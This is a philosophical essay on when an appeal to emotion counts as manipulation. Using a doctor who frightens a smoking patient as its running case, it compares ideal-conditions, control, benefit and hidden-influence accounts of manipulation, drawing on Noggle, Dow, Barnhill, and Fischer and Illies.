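# When an Appeal to Emotion Is Manipulation: Ideal Conditions, Control and Benefit

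## What is being asked when an emotional appeal is called manipulative

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion, and that people usually criticise. Its exact definition is disputed. Many standard examples work on feelings, such as guilt trips, sulking, and stoking a friend's worry to get one's way. An appeal to emotion is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by arousing, strengthening or calming an emotion. The influencer is the person who makes the appeal, and the target is the person whose emotion it works on. Some emotional appeals seem plainly manipulative and others seem fair, and it is hard to say what makes the difference.

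A doctor has a patient who smokes heavily and has early lung disease. She wants him to stop, and she can frighten him in several ways. She can tell him his real odds and let him take the figures home. She can show him photographs of diseased lungs, which add nothing to what he already knows. She can tell him that he will be dead within a year, which she knows is false. She can wait for a day when he arrives gasping and tell him the truth then, with the enrolment form for a stop-smoking course on her desk. Or she can say nothing about his lungs and let him see how angry she will be if he smokes again. Any of these might get him to quit. Hardly anyone would call giving him the figures manipulative, most people would probably call the lie manipulative, and the other cases are less clear.

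Whether an appeal to fear is manipulative is separate from whether it works, because a manipulative warning can succeed where a fair one fails. The Health Care Blog's *Fear-Based Medicine* (2015) reports that decades of research have produced no consensus on whether or how fear can bring about lasting changes in behaviour.

### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

When the doctor gives her patient the figures and answers his questions, she is using rational persuasion: she offers him reasons and evidence and lets him judge them for himself. At the other extreme, she would be coercing him if she refused him the oxygen he needed tonight until he handed over his cigarettes. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), hold that coercion involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably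 expect a rational person to resist them.

Manipulation belongs somewhere in between. One of the earliest philosophical accounts of it, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986), describes a patient who agrees to take a drug although he is not convinced that he should. He agrees because his physician has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting, and he feels intimidated. He could still refuse, but it would be awkward and difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation. The physician's method is pressure, which is influence that makes refusal unpleasant or disadvantageous but leaves the target a reasonable choice.

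A real doctor in Winnipeg went further. According to Caring Magazine's *Doctor knows best*, Rick Ross told all his patients that smokers who had not quit or entered a cessation programme by 1 March would need to find another doctor. Some patients and many journalists objected, while colleagues applauded him. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung disease reports a danger that exists anyway, whereas Ross himself created the prospect of losing a doctor.

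It is implausible that everything between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer very little evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day, but it would be odd to say that he manipulates her. Graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative either, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. Whether a tactic is manipulative also depends on the details of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation lists ten tactics that a man called Irving might use to get a woman called Tonya to change her plans, including making her feel guilty and heightening a fear she has about going ahead. All ten could reasonably be called manipulation, but if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, perhaps there is nothing manipulative about making her feel guilty.

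(Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" for something far more drastic, the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mind. Nothing of that kind is going on in the consulting room.)

### Two questions

One might ask whether the doctor's lie was manipulation and whether it was wrong. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong and, if not, when and why it is wrong.

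People easily confuse whether an appeal is manipulative with whether it is wrong. Suppose the doctor's lie works and the patient is alive ten years later. A nurse says that the doctor manipulated him and was right to do it. A colleague says that it was not manipulation, because the doctor saved his life. They may agree on every fact, including what the doctor said, what the patient felt and what happened as a result. If the colleague takes "manipulation" to mean something like "wrongful influence", his denial only expresses approval of what the doctor did, and he and the nurse don't disagree about what kind of influence it was.

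That is a moralised use of the word, in which wrongness is part of the meaning, as it is with "murder". Allen Wood, who makes this comparison, argues against using the word this way. He thinks moral argument should identify objective facts about a situation that give people good reason to condemn or approve. If we have to know that the doctor did wrong before we can call her manipulative, then calling her manipulative cannot help to explain what was wrong with her action.

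Even without its moralised sense, the word "manipulation" is less neutral than it is in Barnhill's example, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, of a violinist expertly manipulating her violin. A definition can tie manipulation to something people have separate reasons to dislike, such as deception, which would explain its bad name without making it wrong by definition.

On the evaluation question, few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A common counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A milder view is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, so it needs a justification but may have one. On this view, the doctor who lies to save her patient still needs to justify the lie, and if the plain figures would have worked as well, she should have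 used them. A still milder view is that there is only a presumption against manipulation. In some settings that presumption doesn't hold, so a playwright who plays on an audience's feelings, for example, needs no justification.

The patient's benefit can bear on either question, which causes a good deal of confusion. "It was for his own good" may be a reason for saying that the doctor did not manipulate him, or that she did and was justified.

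An influence can also be wrong without being manipulative. Brown and Whiting, in *The ethics of distress*, point out that distressing health advertising risks harming people who never consented to it and cannot withdraw, and they think this holds however well the advertising works. Someone could make that complaint about a poster of a blackened lung without deciding whether the poster manipulates anybody.

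### The parts of an emotion

Separating fear into its parts helps show what the doctor does when she frightens her patient. The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), is a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. He appraises the bear as dangerous, his heart speeds up, he has an unpleasant feeling, his jaw drops, his attention fixes on the bear, and he tends to flee. Theorists disagree about which of these are essential to fear. Scarantino, in *Introduction to Volume II*, finds that the appraisal, the feeling and the tendency to act are enough for working definitions of 35 emotions. On these definitions, fear is a response to the appraisal of danger, with unpleasant feelings of low control and a tendency to avoid the danger. Guilt is a response to the appraisal of oneself as blameworthy, with a painful feeling of moral stain and a tendency to make amends.

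Most emotions also have an object, the thing they are about. Philosophers call the bear the particular object of the hiker's fear. The formal object is danger, the property he implicitly ascribes to the bear by fearing it. People can fear almost anything, but whenever they fear something, they treat it as dangerous.

The doctor can influence each part. She can change the object. A man who came in worried about the price of cigarettes can leave worried about his lungs, or about his daughter growing up without him, even if the doctor told him nothing false. She can change the appraisal by telling him how likely and how bad the disease is, honestly or with inflated figures. She can raise the feeling more directly, with a photograph or a grave voice, and it may rise without any change in his beliefs, just as many people fear flying even though they do not believe it is dangerous. She can also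 influence the tendency to act. A frightened man wants to get away from the danger, and there may be several ways to do that, but a form on the desk makes one of them very easy to take.

The same analysis helps to explain why such appeals misfire. The Center for Practical Bioethics' *COPD Patient Rejects Science on Smoking* (2025) describes Bonnie, whose medical team told her that they could do little to improve her condition if she kept smoking. She became angry. She did not believe that smoking causes health problems, her father had smoked until he died at 94, and she thought health professionals were "always wrong or changing their minds". Because she did not judge smoking to be dangerous, there was no fear for the warning to appeal to.

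### When an emotion fits

An emotion is fitting when it suits its object in kind and in strength. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason says that admiration fits what is admirable and shame fits what is shameful because those objects merit those responses.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives an example of an emotion of the wrong kind. Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. Some sadness or regret would be fitting, but Paul, who secretly dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her instead. Mason's example of an emotion of the wrong strength is Josephine, who feels only slightly ashamed of something very shameful. Her shame has the right object but is too weak. Similarly, if the smoker is in grave danger and feels only slight unease, his fear is weaker than the danger merits, and a doctor who frightens him further may make it more fitting.

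Fit is easily confused with whether an emotion is beneficial or supported by evidence. In the sense that D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) set out in *The moralistic fallacy*, an appropriate, or fitting, emotion is one that accurately presents its object as having certain evaluative features. A newly widowed parent might harm the children by feeling all the grief that the death merits, but the grief would still fit. Terror that gets a man to stop smoking does him good, but that doesn't make it fitting. Good evidence doesn't make an emotion fitting either. If a hospital mixes up its X-rays and a doctor, in good faith, shows her patient a stranger's tumour, the evidence warrants his terror, but the terror does not fit because he has no tumour.

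Philosophers disagree about what makes an emotion fitting. Many think it is accuracy, so that fear fits when it represents something as being as dangerous as it really is. Mason thinks fit requires more than accuracy. He imagines Tony, whose fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous, but who attends to nothing else and is desperate to get away from it. Tony seems to be overreacting, so the strength of his attention and motivation must count as well. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, goes further and denies that emotions are representations that fit by being accurate. If Mason is right, the doctor's photographs could leave the patient's estimate of his risk accurate and still make his fear too strong to be fitting.

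### Three tests, and a doctor who divides them

The main proposals for telling manipulative emotional appeals from fair ones come down to three tests, all of them answers to the identification question.

Under the ideal-conditions test, which Noggle proposed in 1996, an influence is manipulative when the influencer intends it to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. One of the norms for emotions is that they fit the situation.

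On the control test, an emotional appeal is manipulative when it works through an uncontrolled emotion, one that the target could not, at the time, moderate or decline to act on in response to reasons. Joel Rudinow held a similar view in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation explains that he considered pressure manipulative only if the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist.

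According to the benefit test, whether an appeal is manipulative depends at least partly on whether it serves or harms the target's interests. Barnhill's published definition includes a condition of this kind, requiring that the target fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in her self-interest in the circumstances.

The tests can yield different verdicts on the doctor, depending on how one fills in the story. The table uses the simplest form of each test, so the benefit test is based only on benefit.

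| What the doctor does | Ideal-conditions test | Control test | Benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives him the true figures; he thinks them over and stops smoking | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Tells him falsely that he has a year to live; he keeps his head, thinks it over and stops | Manipulative: she means him to fear more than the danger merits | Not manipulative: he could have set the fear aside | Not manipulative: he gains |
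| Tells him the truth while he is gasping and beside himself; he signs the form at once and stops | Not manipulative: so grave a danger merits strong fear | Manipulative: he could not have done otherwise in that state | Not manipulative: he gains |
| Gives the true figures to a man who, as she knows, will lose sleep over them and go on smoking | Not manipulative: his fear fits | Not manipulative: he declines to act on the fear | Manipulative: he is worse off |

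The case of the sleepless smoker is plausible, since The Health Care Blog also points to research suggesting that appeals to fear can do harm. It may sound strange to call the doctor manipulative for telling him the truth, or to clear her of manipulation when she has lied to him for his own good, but someone who holds the benefit test in this bare form has to accept both verdicts.

The doctor who simply lets her anger show raises a different problem. She really will be angry, so her patient's dread of her anger may well be fitting. He could face her anger if he chose, and he is better off for giving in. It seems she could pass all three tests, yet her conduct closely resembles that of the intimidating physician whom Faden, Beauchamp and King gave as an example of manipulation.

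## Whether appealing to emotion bypasses reason

The doctor's cases would be easy to sort if every appeal to emotion were manipulative. She could give her patient the figures, provided she did not give them in order to frighten him, and everything else would be out. There is a short argument for this view:

1. Any influence that bypasses a person's reason is manipulative.
2. Emotion is no part of reason.
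3. So anyone who influences a person by arousing an emotion bypasses that person's reason.
4. Therefore every appeal to emotion is manipulative.

The opening premise is stronger than the familiar remark that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation notes that it is not always clear whether people who make that remark are defining manipulation or only saying something true about it. The argument requires a definition because, even if all manipulation bypasses reason, not everything that bypasses reason is manipulation. When a doctor taps her patient's knee and his leg kicks, his reason plays no part, but she has not manipulated him in the relevant sense.

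### What it takes to bypass reason

Part of the appeal of the idea is that manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion. Part of it comes from a certain kind of example. Suppose subliminal advertising worked the way people imagine: a message to drink Coke appears too briefly for anyone to notice, and the viewers go out and buy one. That would be manipulation if anything is, and the viewers' deliberation would have contributed nothing. (Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much less effective.)

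If bypassing reason means something like that, though, very few emotional appeals do it. None of Irving's ten tactics would qualify, and neither would the doctor's lie. The patient who hears that he has a year to live believes her, fears for his life and concludes that he should stop smoking. He is reasoning throughout, though from a false premise. Eric Cave's idea of influence through unconscious motives would be a similarly demanding standard if it were used to define manipulation in general.

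Joseph Raz's formulation (1988) is looser. Manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't change a person's options, but it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A doctor who withheld oxygen would change what her patient could do, whereas a doctor who lies to him interferes only with how he chooses. On this reading the target still deliberates, but something other than a reason influences his deliberation. If emotions are never reasons, the argument seems to succeed after all.

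But much non-rational influence looks innocent. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby (2012) gives the example of graphic health warnings that tell people nothing new. Suppose a smoker can recite his odds of disease, but knowing them has never affected what he does. Then he sees a photograph of a diseased lung and is afraid. He has learned nothing, yet it would be odd to say that the photograph had perverted his way of deciding, since he may be deciding better than before.

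Appeals to the Golden Rule raise the same problem. Suppose the patient smokes in the car with his daughter in the back, and the doctor asks him to imagine being a child who can't get out. The doctor is appealing to his feelings more than to any fact he lacks. If that is manipulation, then so is much ordinary moral argument.

Someone could accept this and use "manipulation" as a neutral word, calling the photograph and the question about the car harmless manipulation and the lie harmful manipulation. But we would still need to know what separates the harmful kind from the harmless, which is the same question we faced in the doctor's cases.

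### Emotions as premises

The claim that emotion is no part of reason is also open to doubt. In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, Dow (2019) begins with two claims that he thinks have strong intuitive appeal. Persuaders should succeed by giving people grounds that help to justify what they come to believe, and persuaders need not be dispassionate. Both can be true only if an emotion can help to justify a belief. Otherwise we would probably ask speakers to keep emotion out of their speeches. Dow thinks this would be bad, partly because it would favour the white, middle-class men whose manner is already cool over people who speak with more passion.

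Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's speech for women's rights at an 1851 convention in Akron, Ohio. Truth told her audience that she had ploughed, reaped, husked, chopped and mowed, and could do as much work as any man. She also asked why, if a woman had a pint of intellect and a man a quart, the woman could not have her little pint full. According to Dow, the speech invites three emotions. The facts about women's labour invite admiration. That admiration, together with the facts about how women are treated, invites indignation. The picture of men afraid that women will take more than their pint invites ridicule. A listener who feels all this has accepted that opposing women's suffrage is unjust and absurd, and only has to add that one should not oppose something when doing so is unjust and absurd. The emotions can supply the steps of this argument, though a listener could also follow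 it without feeling anything.

Dow takes the idea from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where the state a speech puts its listeners in is one of three kinds of proof, alongside the speaker's character and the argument itself. Aristotle's word for proof is *pistis*, which Dow takes to mean a proper ground for being convinced. To make an audience angry, according to Aristotle, a speaker has to know what state angry people are in, whom they get angry with, and on what grounds. He then presents his opponent as the sort of person people get angry with, who has done the sort of thing that angers them. The listeners' anger is thus a conclusion they draw from what he has told them, and then a premise for their verdict. He can also use one emotion to keep out another, since listeners who envy a claimant will not pity him. Dow contrasts this with a "coffee and cigarettes" view, on which emotion merely perks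 an audience up. Hostility instead inclines a juror to convict, and hope inclines people to expect good things.

An emotion can play this role only if it is the kind of state that can justify a belief. The listener must believe the conclusion because she has inferred it from the premises. The premises must give the conclusion some justification, and she must accept them as true or likely, since nobody can justify a belief by appeal to something she is merely imagining. Dow illustrates this with the prophet Jonah, who told the people of Nineveh that destruction was coming. If they had little reason to believe him, his warning gave them equally little reason to change their ways, however frightened they were.

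So Dow concludes that these emotions must resemble beliefs in two respects: they can be better or worse justified, and anyone who feels one is committed to things being roughly as it represents them. He does not say that emotions are beliefs. People fear dogs they know to be harmless, and music can move someone without changing any of her opinions. But on his account, persuasive emotions cannot rest on mere imagining, as pity for Anna Karenina may, or consist in what Tamar Gendler calls "aliefs", automatic responses that nobody can assess as rational or irrational.

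Dow also thinks emotions cannot provide evidence the way perceptions do. He borrows an argument from Michael Brady about a bull charging across a field. If a colleague tells me it is raining and I then see the rain, I have more evidence than I had. But the bull's horns and speed are my evidence that it is dangerous, and my fear adds nothing to them. Likewise, the smoker's terror is no further evidence that his lungs are in a bad way, and it is only as well founded as the figures that prompted it.

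Dow admits that nobody can establish without empirical evidence whether audiences reason like this. But if they can, arousing an emotion need not bypass reason, and the argument fails at its third step.

His account also suggests that the photograph of the lung can give the smoker a justified fear. The smoker already has good grounds for fear, and they justify his fear if the photograph makes him afraid because of them. They don't justify it if the photograph frightens him only because it is revolting. The same photograph might do either. Similarly, imagining his daughter's discomfort in the car gives the father no premise, but he has one if it leads him to judge that she really is miserable.

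The doctor's lie is harder for Dow to explain. He suggests in a footnote that many or all cases of wrongful manipulation are wrong because the persuader does not offer justifying grounds. But a patient normally has good reason to trust his doctor. When she tells him that he has a year to live, the evidence he has justifies his terror, and he reasons well from that evidence. The problem is that she knows what she told him is false. An appeal can therefore engage someone's reason in just the way Dow describes, and most people would still call it manipulative.

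### Pity, fear and relevance

Logic textbooks have traditionally listed the appeal to pity and the appeal to fear among the informal fallacies, usually on grounds of relevance. A speaker commits the fallacy when the emotion, or whatever prompts it, has no bearing on the conclusion he wants his audience to draw. This objection doesn't imply that emotion has no place in reasoning.

Suppose a man on trial for theft points to his hungry children. Their hunger is no evidence that he didn't take the money, so a juror who acquits him out of pity has made a mistake. If he is convicted, however, the same pity may properly lead the judge to give him a shorter sentence. Aristotle observes that people who sympathise with a defendant tend to think he did nothing wrong, or nothing much. This is a fallacy if they sympathise because he has a nice face, but not if they sympathise because he acted under duress,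 which is relevant to his guilt.

Fear works the same way. The fact that smoking will probably kill the patient is an excellent reason for him to stop, but it can't be his reason for believing that smoking is dangerous, because it already assumes that. The doctor's anger works differently. It gives the patient a reason to put out his cigarette, because the appointment will then be more pleasant, but no reason to think that the cigarette is bad for him.

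However, an appeal's relevance doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. The lie about having a year to live is highly relevant to whether the patient should quit. Conversely, if a tired and sincere junior doctor begs a patient to believe in a treatment because she has worked so hard on it, her argument is bad, but few people would say she is manipulating him. A fallacy is a fault in an argument, and a person can commit one while reasoning alone.

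### What fear does to thinking

Brady holds that an emotion keeps our attention on its object and moves us to look for reasons that bear on whether the emotion is accurate. This is nearly the reverse of the suggestion that emotions could supply premises in principle but stop people thinking in practice. A man with a sudden fear for his lungs, for example, wants to know whether there is anything to be afraid of. The political scientist George Marcus similarly claims that voters rely less on habit and look for more information when they are anxious.

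Research on fear appeals gives this some support. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally had favourable effects on people's attitudes, their intentions, and how they searched for and processed information. The effects were larger on what people thought than on what they intended or did. In the only study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got vaccinated. The finding about information also calls for caution, because a frightened person may search a great deal and read only what alarms her further.

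Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in *Threatening communication*, set a much stricter standard for their meta-analysis. They accepted only experiments that varied a message's threat and its efficacy independently and measured what people did. Efficacy here is roughly how far the message leads people to think that they can do what it recommends and that doing so will help. Six studies qualified. Threat affected behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 of a standard deviation, a fairly modest amount. In broader syntheses, which also count attitudes and intentions, fear appeals have a positive effect on average.

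The effect of fear depended on whether there was anything useful to do, which would be puzzling if fear simply worked like a reflex. Frightened people may have been taking account of their options. Or those who saw no way out may have put the danger out of their minds because they couldn't bear it, which is hardly reasoning. Measurements of behaviour can't distinguish between these explanations, and six studies are not many. Still, they don't support the idea that fear in itself stops people from deliberating. They suggest that the enrolment form on the doctor's desk may matter as much as the photograph.

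An appeal to emotion may bypass reason when a persuader deliberately exploits panic. A patient who signs while gasping for breath may be in no state to weigh anything. That would be because of how frightened he is at that moment, and it would not follow that a calmer patient's fear bypasses his reason.

### Widening "reason"

One response is to give up the sharp separation of reason from emotion and count at least some appeals to emotion as rational persuasion. There are independent grounds for this, including Dow's, and it avoids the implausible conclusion that every emotional appeal is manipulative. But it does little to identify which ones are. As the entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was meant to answer. On the wider understanding of reason, a doctor who frightens her patient with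 true figures and one who frightens him with false figures both go through his reason.

Some philosophers therefore still hold that manipulation is hostile to reason but no longer claim that it bypasses reason. Moti Gorin (2018) describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and he allows that it may leave the target's rationality intact. This fits the lying doctor fairly well, since she said "a year" because it would work, not because it was true. But it is hard to say which reasons count. The patient has an excellent reason to stop smoking, and the lie gets him to do what that reason supports, so in that sense the doctor's influence does track his reasons. It fails to track them only if we also require him to act on reasons that actually hold, and that requirement needs its own defence.

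### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On their view, it does not matter whether the influence works through emotion. A frightening photograph of a diseased lung is not manipulative if it is shown openly and for an obvious purpose. But a doctor who waits for the day when her patient arrives gasping is manipulating him if he has no idea that she chose the moment.

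This explains much of what made the bypassing view attractive. A person can't weigh an influence she doesn't notice, or ask whether she wants to be moved by it. If autonomy requires some critical reflection on one's own motives, hidden influence also interferes with autonomy.

Guilt trips are the obvious difficulty, whether or not the guilt is deserved. A mother tells her son that he must go skiing at Christmas and that she will be quite all right with a tin of soup. He knows exactly what she is doing. Barnhill observes that people can be fully aware that someone is manipulating them into feeling guilty, and still feel guilty and act on it. Nagging and peer pressure are usually just as open, and so was the physician who made it plain that a refusal would upset him.

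A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that these are not cases of manipulation. If the son really cannot resist, his mother has coerced him. If he can, he has knowingly given in to a bad reason, and the decision is his own. Neither part of this reply seems convincing. A coercer changes what her victim can reasonably choose, and a man who can't bring himself to disappoint his mother is not in the same position as a man threatened with a gun. The son who could have resisted did make his own decision, but so do most people who give in to a guilt trip, and guilt trips are among the first examples of manipulation people give. A good theory can justify revising ordinary usage, but excluding most guilt trips would be a large revision.

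Perhaps the influencer has to hide their intention. Radim Belohrad (2019) argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield (2020) argues that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. These accounts fit Iago, who wants Othello to think him a friend, but not teenagers who press a classmate to have a cigarette. The classmate knows that they want him to smoke, and they couldn't plausibly deny it.

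The hiddenness criterion also counts too many cases as manipulation. A doctor who speaks a little more slowly to calm a panicking patient influences him in a way he doesn't notice and could not easily discover, but it would be strange to accuse her of manipulating him.

### Making an end more or less attractive

In *Modulated feelings*, Fischer and Illies (2018) return to an account of manipulation centred on emotion. They propose that one person manipulates another when three conditions hold. First, the influencer gets the target to do, desire or believe what the influencer wants. Second, he does so without force or the threat of it, so the target could have acted otherwise. Third, he does so by changing how emotionally attractive some end is to the target, which makes her more or less inclined to act on it.

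Fischer and Illies derive the last condition from an account of action in Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. People pursue an end because they think it is good in itself, useful or pleasant, and others can influence them in each respect. A person who argues that primates have rights offers a new end worth having for its own sake. A seller who lowers his price makes a purchase more useful. Someone who puts sugar on a child's porridge makes eating it more pleasant. Fischer and Illies consider this manipulation, along with the soft music in a shopping mall. They call their proposal the pleasurable-ends model.

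On this account, the doctor who lets her patient see how angry she will be is clearly manipulating him. She makes smoking less attractive by attaching her anger to it, without giving him any reason to think it dangerous. Fischer and Illies find the same method in *Sense and Sensibility*, where Fanny Dashwood's husband abandons his plan to help his half-sisters partly because disagreeing with her is so unpleasant. Neither woman needs to hide anything. An open guilt trip is also manipulation on this account, since the son no longer looks forward to skiing.

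Fischer and Illies accept that manipulation normally bypasses reason, at least to some extent, but deny that this makes it wrong in itself, so they don't condemn appeals to emotion in general. They argue that the target remains free to ignore the pull of an attractive end, so the manipulator need not have harmed her or reduced her to an object. The purpose may also be good, as when a canteen displays salad as temptingly as another displays chips. On their view, "manipulation" is a descriptive word, and the model answers only the identification question.

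Their argument from freedom is weaker than it looks. They say that a manipulated person could always have done otherwise, but they also allow that strong erotic attraction may have an irresistible effect on someone who is fully aware of what is happening. If so, either this is not a case of manipulation or manipulated people are not always free to resist. Even a person who can resist may have a complaint, since someone has tried to get her to act on something other than reasons. Gorin considers this disrespectful, and to that extent wrong, even if it does no harm.

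The model is also difficult to apply where reasons and feelings come together. When a doctor gives a patient true figures about lung disease, smoking becomes less attractive to a patient who takes them in. Fischer and Illies would say that this is persuasion, because the doctor works mainly through reasons, but that her persuasion has a manipulative dimension if she presents the figures in an emotionally charged way. They concede that the line is not sharp and that most emotions probably have some implicit reasoning at their core. Dow would say that this reasoning can make an emotional appeal legitimate. Sojourner Truth's audience felt indignant because she had given them grounds for indignation, so on his view her appeal had no manipulative dimension.

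Fischer and Illies's own main example illustrates the disagreement. In 1990, before the First Gulf War, a young woman called Nayirah wept as she told an informal congressional hearing that Iraqi soldiers had taken incubators from a Kuwaiti hospital and left the babies to die on the floor. The story was invented. She was the daughter of the Kuwaiti ambassador, had never worked at the hospital, and appeared as part of a campaign by the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Fischer and Illies attribute the manipulation to her performance and its effect on people's emotions, and treat the lie as a separate matter. But suppose she had been a nurse, her story had been true, and she had wept just as hard. Her audience would have felt the same pity and anger, and most people would think they were right to. It is hard to explain why her actual testimony was manipulative without mentioning that it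 was false.

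## The test of ideal conditions: emotions that fall short of their norms

Nayirah's testimony is an easy case for the ideal-conditions test. On Noggle's account, anyone who helped arrange it and knew the story was false was manipulating the audience, because they were trying to arouse pity and anger that the facts did not merit. A real nurse who wept just as hard over a true story would work on people's feelings in the same way, but she would not be manipulating anyone, because she would be trying to arouse feelings that the situation merits.

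Noggle arrived at this view by asking what a varied set of examples have in common. A swindler poses as a police officer and asks a woman to withdraw her savings. An advertiser suggests, without quite lying, that a car will make its owner young and sexy. Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn the stones into bread. A man sulks until his friend gives in. The students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle finds an attempt to lead someone astray in all of these cases. Several of them involve no deception, so manipulation can't simply be a form of deceit.

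### Three levers

Noggle compares the manipulator to someone who operates a machine by its levers. A person's levers are belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting, which she already tries to reach when she thinks, chooses and feels. Manipulating her means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to all and only the true beliefs that are relevant to their situation. A manipulator can therefore use the truth, by drawing attention to something irrelevant. Noggle imagines two rivals for the same person's affection at a dinner. One is a chemist whose brooding about his work annoys the person they both admire. The other mentions a new finding in the chemist's field. The finding is real, and the chemist may be grateful to hear of it, but his rival means it to distract him from the evening.

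Desires should match a person's own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is failing to do what one judges best. A friend who waves a cigarette at someone trying to quit smoking is trying to make him want the cigarette more than he thinks he should. Skinner's students made him want to move towards the door without making him believe he had a reason to go there.

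An emotion should rest on true beliefs. It should also be of the right kind, which is why Paul was manipulating Peter when he tried to turn Peter's disappointment about the picnic into anger. Noggle takes a further norm from Ronald de Sousa's *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), that emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most in the situation. Emotions influence what people notice, which questions they ask and which options they take seriously. Fear, for example, makes people attend to an approaching tornado.

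With A for the influencer and T for the target, the definition is as follows:

Person A acts manipulatively toward person T if and only if A tries to make at least one of T's beliefs, desires or emotions fall further short of the ideals that A thinks apply to it than it otherwise would.

Since trying is enough, a doctor who lies to her patient has still acted manipulatively if the patient laughs off the lie. The words "than it otherwise would" are there because hardly anyone's attitudes are ideal to begin with. The reference to what A thinks is the controversial part.

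On Noggle's account, rational agents aim to have true beliefs, to reason from what is relevant and to act on the result. Emotions are central to moral agency because they attach people to what and whom they care about. Someone who tries to frustrate these aims fails to respect the target's agency and treats her as less than a person, so Noggle considers manipulation pro tanto wrong.

### What an emotion brings to attention

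The norm about salience explains cases in which nobody acquires a false belief. Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed to take turns, and last time they went where Hansel wanted, but he sulks anyway. Gretel already knows his preference, so he need not be trying to change her beliefs. He is playing on her sympathy so that she will give his preference more weight than her own, although it should get less because it is her turn to choose.

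Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may be planning a large lay-off, and Jack reminds her of it so that she will be too anxious to hold out against him. Her anxiety may fit its object, since her job may really be at risk, but it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit.

The doctor lets her patient see how angry she will be if he smokes again. His dread may suit her anger, and if that were all that mattered, she would pass the test. But the decision concerns his lungs, so her mood should hardly count. If she intends it to weigh heavily, she is trying to make it more salient than it should be, and on Noggle's full account she is manipulating him.

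Jill's case suggests that salience is a separate norm from fit, even though on Mason's view the strength of a person's attention affects whether her emotion fits. Jill may be giving her job exactly as much attention as the danger merits, but Jack is still wrong to bring her job into this conversation.

An influencer can use the same means to move someone in either direction. Suppose a campaigner describes starving children in vivid detail because she thinks her listener gives their suffering too little weight. She is working on his feelings, but towards what she considers the right setting. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling and does not count it as manipulation. A psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment is likewise giving therapy. The photograph of a diseased lung belongs here too. If the smoker fears his disease less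 than he should, a doctor who uses the photograph to correct this is counselling him. If she keeps going until he is more frightened than she thinks he ought to be, she is manipulating him. (Moti Gorin denies that manipulators always aim away from the ideal.)

### A guilt trip and a jealous husband

Barnhill describes two cases in which a father, Mike, spends a weekend with his daughter Janice. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Mike thinks she should save her money, and he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike keeps telling her that she did wrong and should return it. She feels guilty and gives it back. Barnhill counts only the first case as manipulation.

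Noggle's norms explain the difference. Nobody deserves blame for booking a holiday, so Janice's guilt rests on a false appraisal. It also leads her to give her parents' fear more weight than it should have in an adult's decision about her own holiday, and it distracts her from the money, which is what Mike really cares about. If Mike knows this, he is trying to move her guilt away from its ideal setting in several ways. In the case where Janice stole, she has done something she should feel guilty about, and Mike is trying to make her feel that guilt.

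Many real guilt trips fall between these two. If Janice had promised to look after her mother that fortnight, some guilt would be fitting. Mike would then be manipulating her only if he was trying to make her feel guiltier than he thought she deserved, or to make her guilt count for more than it should.

Iago works on belief and emotion together. He drops hints about Desdemona and Cassio, and Othello begins to see evidence in things he would otherwise have ignored, such as a handkerchief in Cassio's possession. Othello's jealousy would be appropriate only if Desdemona were unfaithful, and Iago knows she is not. De Sousa's point about attention helps explain why the scheme works so well. A jealous man keeps asking whether his wife has betrayed him and finds answers that make him more jealous.

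If Desdemona had been unfaithful, some jealousy would have been fitting. But Iago also plays on Othello's anger, and Othello ends up murdering her. Iago would still be manipulating Othello if he was trying to arouse more rage than he himself thought adultery merited.

### Whose ideals?

It is fairly obvious what the target ought to feel in these cases, but in other cases it often isn't. Reasonable people disagree about whether a slight calls for anger or only annoyance, and nobody has a procedure for working out which facts are relevant to a decision. Noggle therefore considers three standards: the objectively correct ideals, the target's own ideals, and the ideals the influencer thinks apply to the target.

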